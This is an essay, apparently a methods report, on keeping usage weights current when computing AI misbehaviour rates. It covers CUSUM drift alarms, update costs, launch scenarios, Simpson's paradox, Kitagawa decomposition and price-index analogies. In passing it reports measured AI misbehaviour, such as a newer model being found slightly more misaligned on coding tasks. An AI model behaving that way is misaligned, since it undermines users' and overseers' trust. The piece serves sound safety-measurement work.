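Launches are the most obvious trigger for re-estimating the weights, since developers know the dates in advance. Multimedia grew to 7.8% of ChatGPT messages, which OpenAI links to the release of ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026. New tools, lower prices and wider access are also reasons to re-estimate.

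The largest single shift in the score in Zara's record came in late May, seven weeks after the most recent release, and nothing in the firm's records explained it. An evaluator who checked only after releases would not have seen it until mid-July.

An evaluator can also re-estimate the weights when the distance d between the old and new mix exceeds a threshold. The staleness error cannot exceed d (r_max − r_min), so the threshold is the tolerance divided by (r_max − r_min). In the running example this is 5.9 / 390, or about 1.5 percentage points.

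Sampling noise can set off this trigger even when nothing has changed, especially if there are many categories. With 20 equally common categories and 1,000 items, the measured d would average about 5.5 points from chance alone, and with 100,000 items it would still average about 0.55. The evaluator should subtract the amount expected from chance, or merge categories with similar rates before calculating d.

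Growth in the "other" category suggests that the classification is out of date. On ChatGPT, the combined share of the topics grouped earlier as self-expression, other and unclear more than doubled in about two years, though some of that growth is ordinary self-expression. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) found a similar change in which models were used. DeepSeek's models dominated the traffic early in the year, newer ones such as Qwen3-32B became prominent later, and the share going to all models outside the leading group grew. A list of the main models from the first month would have covered less and less of the traffic.

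The tolerance also determines how much "other" can grow before it needs to be split into new categories. If the requests in "other" could have any rate between 10 and 400 per 100,000, each percentage point of share it gains widens the range of possible scores by 3.9. Once "other" has grown by 1.5 points, the added range could be as large as the whole tolerance, and the evaluator should read a sample of those requests (or have a model do so) and create new categories.

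### Distinguishing a change from noise

Suppose an evaluator labels 1,000 turns a week and reacts whenever the agentic share is more than 1.5 percentage points away from 5%. Chance alone would trigger a reaction in 2–3% of weeks, so most years would include at least one false alarm. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the evaluator would then miss small, lasting shifts.

Factories have dealt with this problem since the 1950s using an algorithm called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It adds up small deviations from week to week, so a lasting shift builds up while random noise mostly cancels. To detect a rise in agentic use from 5% to 6.5%, the evaluator starts a running total at zero and updates it each week:

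total = max(0, previous total + measured share − 5.75)

The value 5.75 is halfway between the two shares. In an ordinary week the measured share is usually below it, so the total falls back toward zero. The evaluator raises an alarm when the total exceeds a chosen threshold, here 2.25.

| Week | Measured share | Share − 5.75 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | −0.45 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.6% | −1.15 | 0 |
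| 3 | 6.4% | +0.65 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 6.1% | +0.35 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 6.6% | +0.85 | 1.85 |
| 6 | 6.3% | +0.55 | 2.40 |

The alarm comes in week 6, although no single week was very unusual. Chance alone would produce a share as high as 6.6% roughly once a year.

With 1,000 turns a week and a threshold of 2.25, false alarms would occur less than once every ten years on average if sampling noise were the only source of variation. A real rise to 6.5% would usually take three or four weeks to detect. Lowering the threshold would shorten this delay but cause more false alarms. Labelling more turns would reduce both the delay and the false alarms.

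The total also suggests when the change began. It was last at zero in week 2, so the evaluator should probably estimate the new share using only data from week 3 onward. The share averages 6.35% over weeks 3 to 6, which would raise the score from 29.5 to about 34.8 per 100,000. This estimate may be slightly too high, because an alarm is more likely when noise pushes the share up. A fresh sample would correct this.

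School holidays and other cycles can trigger CUSUM as easily as a lasting change can. An evaluator with more than a year of data could subtract the usual seasonal pattern first. Detecting falls in the share requires a separate running total that works in the opposite direction.

With ten categories, an evaluator would need 20 totals, which together could give a false alarm as often as every six months. It seems better to recalculate the weighted rate each week, using the new shares and the old category rates, and run CUSUM on that one number. The alarm then responds mainly to shifts between categories with very different rates. It would still miss changes in the category rates themselves, which only new tests can reveal.

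### How often developers publish

Anthropic has published its Economic Index at irregular intervals. *EconomicIndex*, its public collection of the underlying data, includes a release dated 27 March 2025. Anthropic (2025) published the next edition nearly six months later, on 15 September. The next two editions came four months later, on 15 January 2026, and a little over two months after that, on 24 March. Another followed in June, and in mid-November Anthropic still gave 26 June as the date of the latest update.

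OpenAI's updates have been more regular. In the February 2026 report that introduced Signals, OpenAI (2026) promised quarterly updates, and it has since published them in May, August and October.

By the time either company publishes, its data are already several weeks old.

| Series | Last day of data | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Index | 11 August 2025 | 15 September 2025 | 35 days |
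| Economic Index | 20 November 2025 | 15 January 2026 | 56 days |
| Economic Index | 12 February 2026 | 24 March 2026 | 40 days |
| Signals | 31 March 2026 | 11 May 2026 | 41 days |
| Signals | 30 June 2026 | 6 August 2026 | 37 days |
| Signals | 30 September 2026 | 26 October 2026 | 26 days |

The safe interval starts at the middle of the sampling window, so it includes these delays. With the drift in the running example, the weights from all three Economic Index editions in the table would have reached their one-month limit before publication. If OpenAI publishes its next update in late January, its September figures will be more than four months old by then, and the error in the running example would have grown to about 26 per 100,000, nearly as large as the original score.

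Re-estimating the weights quarterly seems frequent enough for consumer chat topics, unless a behaviour's rates differ enormously between topics. This is probably too slow for agentic use.

Since the June 2026 edition, Anthropic has sampled conversations every day but published most results as monthly totals. This is sensible because Anthropic can watch for sudden changes internally, while outsiders get figures that a single odd day barely affects. OpenAI smooths some of its charts with a 28-day moving average, which always contains four of each weekday. The average describes the mix about two weeks earlier, so if agentic use were gaining 1.5 points a month, the average would understate it by about 0.7 points.

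### The cost of an update

Counting labelled conversations takes very little compute. *Intent-Aware Caching for Efficient LLM Serving* (2026) describes a system that predicts which stored computations a chatbot will need again, based partly on the kind of request. The system re-estimated its statistics from the latest 10,000 conversations in about 1.4 seconds on an ordinary processor. The update was this fast because the server's logs already included the label for each request. In tests on WildChat, the system kept a clear advantage over a standard method in every period.

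Most developers have to produce the labels first, and rare categories make this expensive. A random sample of 1,000 turns contains only about five from a category that makes up 0.5% of turns. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) describes a similar problem at Pinterest, the image-sharing site, where a language model labels a sample of posts every day to measure the share of viewed content in certain categories.

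Pinterest oversamples posts that are likely to belong to the category, based on a score each post already has. If it sampled in proportion to views, about 80% of the sample would come from the lowest tenth of the score range, and each band with a score above 0.3 would provide about 2%. With oversampling, every band provides at least 7%, and the top two provide 14% and 16%. Pinterest then gives the oversampled posts less weight in the analysis, so the estimated shares still describe what people see. A developer could do the same for agentic use by oversampling conversations with many tool calls.

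Frequent updates also make it harder to protect privacy. Suppose a developer labels 100,000 messages a month and hides any category with fewer than 100. A category with a 0.2% share has about 200 messages in the monthly figures but only about 46 in a weekly sample, so weekly publication would hide it. If the developer adds the same amount of random noise to every count, the noise is more than four times as large relative to a weekly count as to a monthly one. Each release reveals a little more about the people in the data, so a developer that wants to limit how much it reveals over a year has to add more noise when it publishes more often. Using the weekly counts only internally avoids much of this, though automated systems still have to process more people's conversations.

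Staff also have to check the classifier, investigate alarms and explain why scores have changed. Every new set of weights makes scores harder to compare over time.

Zhang and Esposito turn the balance between cost and accuracy into a formula. Let c be the cost of an update, v the variance of the weekly movement, and κ the cost of one week with an error of one point, with the cost rising as the square of the error. If each update is precise, the average weekly cost of updating every h weeks is c/h for the updates plus κvh/2 for the errors that build up between them. The cheapest interval is

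h = √(2c / (κv))

Suppose an update costs $2,000, a one-point error costs $500 a week, and agentic use typically moves 0.5 points a week, so that v = 0.25. The best interval is √32 weeks, or nearly six weeks. If automated labelling cut the cost of an update to $125, the best interval would fall to about ten days. The interval is proportional to the square root of the update cost, so making updates 16 times cheaper justifies updating only four times as often.

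The difficult number to estimate is κ, because it requires putting a price on a slightly wrong safety score. Zhang and Esposito had neither the cost of a batch nor the cost of an error for Zara, so they did not calculate a best interval. An evaluator without these numbers can still use the tolerance method, which only requires deciding how wrong the score may be.

### Before a launch

No schedule can provide the weights for a product that has not launched, because there is no usage to measure. Williams and colleagues say that readers should treat forecasts like theirs as estimates for the sampled traffic. An evaluator can also calculate the score for several plausible mixes of use and report the range.

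Suppose a developer is about to release a new model together with better agent features. In testing, the new model misbehaves 8 times per 100,000 turns in chat and 300 times per 100,000 in agentic use. The old model's rates were 10 and 400. The developer wants a forecast for three months from now.

| Scenario | Agentic share | Weighted rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The mix stays the same | 5% | 22.6 |
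| The trend of 1.5 points a month continues | 9.5% | 35.7 |
| Agentic turns grow 2.5-fold at launch | 11.6% | 41.9 |
| Agentic use reaches a fifth of turns | 20% | 66.4 |

The new model is safer in both kinds of use, but in three of the four scenarios people would encounter the behaviour more often than the current rate of 29.5 per 100,000. The break-even point is an agentic share of about 7.4%. A developer who reported only the first row would describe the model's improvement correctly but give a misleading forecast of what will happen after launch.

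Past launches are the best source for the scenarios, and the 2.5-fold increase is modelled on the launch of ChatGPT Work. Trends are less reliable because they can reverse, as delegation on Claude.ai did, so one scenario should always assume no change. If the launch could create a use that fits no existing category, the evaluator should add a scenario for it with a range of possible rates.

The evaluator can use the same test results for every scenario because the category rates are the same in every row. But the sample must include enough agentic tasks for the scenario where their share is highest, so the evaluator should test several times as many as their current share would require.

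An evaluator who can assign probabilities to the scenarios can also report an average. If the scenarios have probabilities of 30%, 40%, 20% and 10%, from the top row to the bottom, the expected agentic share is 9.6% and the expected score is about 36. The range is still worth publishing, because a developer may want stronger safeguards ready in case the last scenario comes true.

After the launch, measured weights can replace the scenarios. Williams and colleagues checked their GPT-5.4 forecasts against traffic from the 7th to the 21st day after release. This window leaves out the first rush of curious users and covers two full weeks.

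## Comparing scores from different periods when the weights have changed

In the launch example, the new model misbehaves less than the old one in both chat (8 times per 100,000 turns, down from 10) and agentic use (300, down from 400). But if agentic use grows from 5% to 20% of turns, the weighted rate rises from 29.5 to 66.4 per 100,000, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

The table shows the weighted rate for each model under each usage mix.

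| | 5% agentic | 20% agentic |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 29.5 | 88.0 |
| New model | 22.6 | 66.4 |

A developer could truthfully announce either a 23% fall or a 125% rise, depending on which mix is applied to each model. To find out whether the new model is better, an evaluator should compare both models under the same mix. The new model's rate is 23% lower with the old mix and 25% lower with the new one. To find out whether people will encounter the behaviour more often, the evaluator should compare the old model under the old mix with the new model under the new mix, which gives the rise from 29.5 to 66.4.

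### Splitting the change between rates and shares

In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published a way to divide the difference between two overall rates. Demographers wanted to know, for example, how much of the gap between two populations' death rates came from one population being older. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out her formula. In the notation used here, it is

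R_new − R_old = Σ ½ (w_k,new + w_k,old)(r_k,new − r_k,old) + Σ ½ (r_k,new + r_k,old)(w_k,new − w_k,old)

The first sum is the part of the change that comes from the categories' rates, and the second is the part that comes from their shares. For the two models:

| Kind of use | From the rates | From the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.875 × (8 − 10) = −1.75 | 9 × (0.80 − 0.95) = −1.35 |
| Agentic | 0.125 × (300 − 400) = −12.5 | 350 × (0.20 − 0.05) = +52.5 |
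| Total | −14.25 | +51.15 |

Better behaviour lowered the score by about 14 per 100,000, and the shift toward agentic use raised it by about 51. Together, these changes add up to the actual rise of 36.9.

Kitagawa also gave a version with three parts. The lower rates change the score by −6.9 at the old weights, and the new shares change it by +58.5 at the old rates. The remaining −14.7 is an interaction. It arises because the improvement in agentic use applies to four times as large a share of turns after the shift. The two-part formula assigns half of the interaction to each part, while the split used earlier for within-category drift assigns all of it to the rates, making their part −21.6. A developer should state which version it used, because the reduction attributed to the better model ranges from 6.9 to 21.6.

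The calculation needs only the shares and the rates. Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that researchers can do it without the individual records, which helps when those records are private. Outsiders could therefore check a developer's explanation of why a score changed without seeing any conversations.

In the disempowerment data from *Who's in Charge?*, changes in both the rates and the shares seem to have raised the score. The riskiest domains gained share, but the rate within this group also rose, so the paper concluded that the change in shares could not explain the whole increase.

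However, the rates can rise even if the model hasn't changed. The researchers also found more signs of vulnerability among users, who may simply have become more comfortable disclosing it. Kitagawa's formula would count the effect of such shifts within a category as part of the change in rates.

OpenAI isolated the model's contribution by running GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on the same sample of staff coding tasks, drawn from use of both models. It found the newer model slightly more misaligned in several categories, though nearly all of the misbehaviour was of low severity. If half of such a sample comes from each period, its weights are the average of the old and new ones. The difference between the two models' overall rates then equals the first part of Kitagawa's formula and is unaffected by drift within categories.

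Since a release can also change what people ask for, the new model may be responsible for some of the +51 as well.

### Fixed weights and current weights

Statistical offices face a similar choice when they measure inflation. Prices correspond to the rates of misbehaviour, and the quantities people buy correspond to the usage weights. A Laspeyres index divides the cost of the earlier period's purchases at later prices by their cost at earlier prices. A Paasche index does the same with the later period's purchases. For the two models, the Laspeyres index is 22.6 / 29.5 = 0.77 and the Paasche index is 66.4 / 88 = 0.75.

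Fixed weights let a developer compare any number of releases, because the score changes only when the rates do. But the weights may describe a pattern of use that is disappearing. Suppose a different new model has a rate of 15 in chat and 320 in agentic use. It looks slightly worse than its predecessor with the old weights (about 30 against 29.5) but 14% better with the new weights (76 against 88). The second comparison is the relevant one for today's users.

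Fixed weights also tend to overstate inflation. When a product becomes relatively expensive, people buy less of it and more of the alternatives, but a fixed-weight index keeps counting the old quantities. Economists call this error substitution bias. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Relative Importance and Weight Information for the Consumer Price Indexes* gives substitution as the reason outdated weights usually produce higher estimates of inflation.

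Scores for AI models could have a similar bias. If people hand more work to agents because agents have become more reliable, old weights understate the improvement. In the running example, the bias is small (23% against 25%) because the two rates fell by similar proportions.

An advisory commission on the US index recommended "superlative" indices as a remedy, according to *Re-examining the Cost-of-Living Index and the Biases of Price Indices*. One is the Fisher index, the geometric mean of the Laspeyres and Paasche indices. For the two models, the Fisher index is √(0.766 × 0.755) ≈ 0.76, a 24% improvement.

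Current weights are the right choice for estimating how often people encounter a behaviour now. But when each score in a series uses the weights of its own period, switching to a worse model can look like an improvement. For example, if the developer went back to the old model just as agentic use returned to 5%, the score would fall from 66.4 to 29.5.

Current weights also arrive late. BLS compiles a second index that reflects recent changes in what people buy, but cannot produce its final figures in real time because the spending data lag behind the price data.

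### Chain-linking

Chain-linking is a compromise between fixed and current weights. The evaluator compares each model with its predecessor using the weights in force at the time, then multiplies the ratios together. Suppose a third model lowers the agentic rate from 300 to 240 and leaves the chat rate at 8. With the newer weights, the score falls from 66.4 to 54.4, a ratio of 0.82. If the first model's index is 100, the second's is 77 and the third's is 63. With the original weights throughout, the third's would be 66.

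Multiplying an index of 63 by the amount of traffic does not predict the number of incidents, because the index is not a frequency. A chained index can also move away from the true value over time, a problem known as chain drift.

Suppose an update halves the agentic rate from 400 to 200, and people respond by using agents for 20% of turns instead of 5%. A later update accidentally raises the rate back to 400. The chat rate stays at 10 throughout. The first link, with the 5% weights, is 19.5 / 29.5 = 0.66. The second, with the 20% weights, is 88 / 48 = 1.83. Their product is 1.21, so the model appears 21% worse than at the start, although both rates are back where they began. An evaluator can catch this by also comparing the first and last models directly on one set of weights.

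Developers sometimes need to link old and new scores because the test itself has changed. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), an update of a benchmark for workplace agents, reports that GPT-4 scored 49% on the old version and 57% on the corrected one, so the corrections added eight percentage points.

A correction measured on one model may not suit another, so adding eight points to every old score could introduce errors. When OpenAI began adjusting its scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, for answer length, GPT-5.4's score fell by 1.7 points and GPT-5.1's fell by 13.3, which moved GPT-5.1 from first to last among the five models listed.

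Rerunning the older models is safer where they are still available. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) warns that scores in earlier system cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because the company's policies, graders and datasets change. Instead, it puts new scores for earlier models in the same table. But those scores come from the latest versions of the earlier models, which may not behave as they did at launch.

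### How the US moved to yearly weights

For the first 50 years of the consumer price index, BLS updated the spending weights roughly every 10 to 15 years. It began updating them every two years in 2002 and every year in January 2023.

BLS's *2023 CPI Weight Information* explains the latest change. Under the old schedule, the 2023 index would have used spending from 2019 and 2020, but BLS used spending from 2021 instead. This cut the average lag between purchases and their use in the index from 36 months to 24. BLS wanted more relevant weights and less substitution bias, and sudden changes in spending during the pandemic were another reason to study the question. Petrol's share of spending fell from 3.37% in 2019 to 2.57% in 2020, for example, but the weight based on both years was 2.98%.

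BLS considered yearly updates in the late 1990s but worried that they would cause chain drift, as it recounts in *Weight (wait) up! Increasing the Relevance of Consumer Price Index Weights* (2023). Later research found no significant drift from yearly updates and showed that one year of spending data was enough for reliable weights.

Changing the weights had little effect on measured inflation. BLS calculated that yearly weights would have lowered it by 0.031 percentage points a year between 2002 and 2020. After the 2023 update, BLS published the index with both the old and new weights. Over the first six months of that year, the index rose 2.80% with the new weights and 2.82% with the old ones, though the gap was wider for some categories, such as recreation (2.35% against 2.72%). BLS did the same in 2026, when January's increase was 0.37% with the new weights and 0.40% with the old.

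Evaluators could easily copy this practice, which would mean reporting 22.6 and 66.4 side by side. The yearly interval suits them less well, because petrol's share moved by 0.8 points in the first year of a pandemic, whereas the share of Claude Code sessions spent operating software moved by 7 points in six months.

### Where the comparison with prices fails

A price index is designed to exclude the effect of changes in what people buy, but the equivalent changes in how people use AI can matter for safety. If a household switches from buses to taxis, it spends more on transport, but this isn't inflation because neither fare has gone up. If people switch from chat to agents, they encounter more misbehaviour, even if the rate of misbehaviour hasn't gone up in either. Price indices are therefore a good precedent for judging whether a model has improved, but not for estimating how often people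 will encounter a behaviour.

For the same reason, the small effect of new weights on inflation should not reassure evaluators. In the running example, changing the weights barely affects the measured improvement but triples the new model's score.

New kinds of use are harder to handle because they have no earlier rate to link to. Suppose always-on agents take over 2% of turns from chat and misbehave 1,000 times per 100,000 turns. This raises the new model's score from 66.4 to 86.2 per 100,000. The score on the old weights stays at 22.6 because those weights have no category for always-on agents. Kitagawa's formula doesn't work for the new category either, since it requires an old rate.

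A chained index could include always-on agents once the evaluator had measured them twice. It would then show whether they were improving, but it would never include the rise caused by their arrival.

The evaluator might get the missing rate by running the old model in the new product. But the result could be misleading if the old model can't do the work, since an agent that stops at the first step has little chance to delete anything. It seems better to list the new use separately. Of the rise from 29.5 to 86.2, the evaluator would attribute 20 to always-on agents and divide the other 36.7 between rates and shares as before.

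### What to publish with a score

Developers should publish each category's rate and weight, not just the weighted rate. With those numbers for two periods, readers can calculate all four scores in the first table, split the change into the part due to rates and the part due to weights, or apply weights that fit their own use. A company that uses a model mainly for agentic work, for example, needs the agentic rate far more than the average.

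The weights and the rates also need dates, because they may come from different periods. Williams and colleagues label each simulated rate with the model that wrote the replies and the deployment that supplied the conversations, so the rate for GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's traffic is labeled "5.4 → 5.2". Adding the first and last days of the traffic to the label would show how old the weights are.

Gaps in the data belong in the report too. BLS's *2027 CPI Weight Information* explains that a lapse in government funding stopped the agency from collecting spending data in October and November 2025, and describes how the agency will adjust the remaining months.

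An improvement can look larger or smaller depending on what is counted. On conversations where users had flagged factual errors, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often because it made more claims in each one. OpenAI states the unit more clearly for harassment. It estimates that about 0.056% of conversation turns with GPT-5.5 would potentially violate the harassment policy, based on GPT-5.4's traffic and before any safeguards outside the model.

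A version number helps readers notice when the method has changed, including when a new classifier has caused apparent drift. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, numbers each version of its Intelligence Index and publishes the weights. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists four categories in version 5.0.1, each weighted at 25%. The firm chose these weights rather than basing them on measured usage. When Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1.1 in August, scores rose slightly because the grading had improved. Without the version number, readers could have mistaken the increase for progress in the models.

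Developers should also publish how many turns they tested and how often the behaviour occurred in each category. With 100,000 turns per model under the old mix, the evaluator would expect about 30 occurrences for the old model and 23 for the new one. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much by chance about a third of the time. With a million turns per model, the expected counts would be 295 and 226, and chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.
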